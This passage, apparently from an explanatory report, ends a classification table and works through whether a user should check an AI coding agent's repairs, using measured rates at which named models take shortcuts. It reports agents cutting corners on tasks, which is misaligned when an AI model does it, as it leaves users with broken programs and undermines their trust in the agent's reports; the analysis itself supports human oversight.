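| **Nearest other class** | Threat-vulnerable, if checks become free (10 minutes); absolutely stable, if the AI's score favours careful work (5 points) |
| **Third parties** | People who rely on the program; the developer, who earns money from the agent |

The user can use this record to decide whether to check the agent's work. If the agent takes shortcuts with probability q, the user loses an average of 600q minutes by trusting it and 10 + 50q minutes by checking. At 0.8 per cent, the rate Gray Swan measured for GPT-6.2 Astra, the user loses about 5 minutes by trusting and about 10 by checking. At Claude Fable 5.2's rate of 4.1 per cent, the losses are about 25 minutes and 12 minutes. If the user always checks its work, the agent saves time as long as it takes shortcuts on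 fewer than 70 per cent of tasks. Once the agent has its own record on similar repairs, the user should use that instead of these rates.
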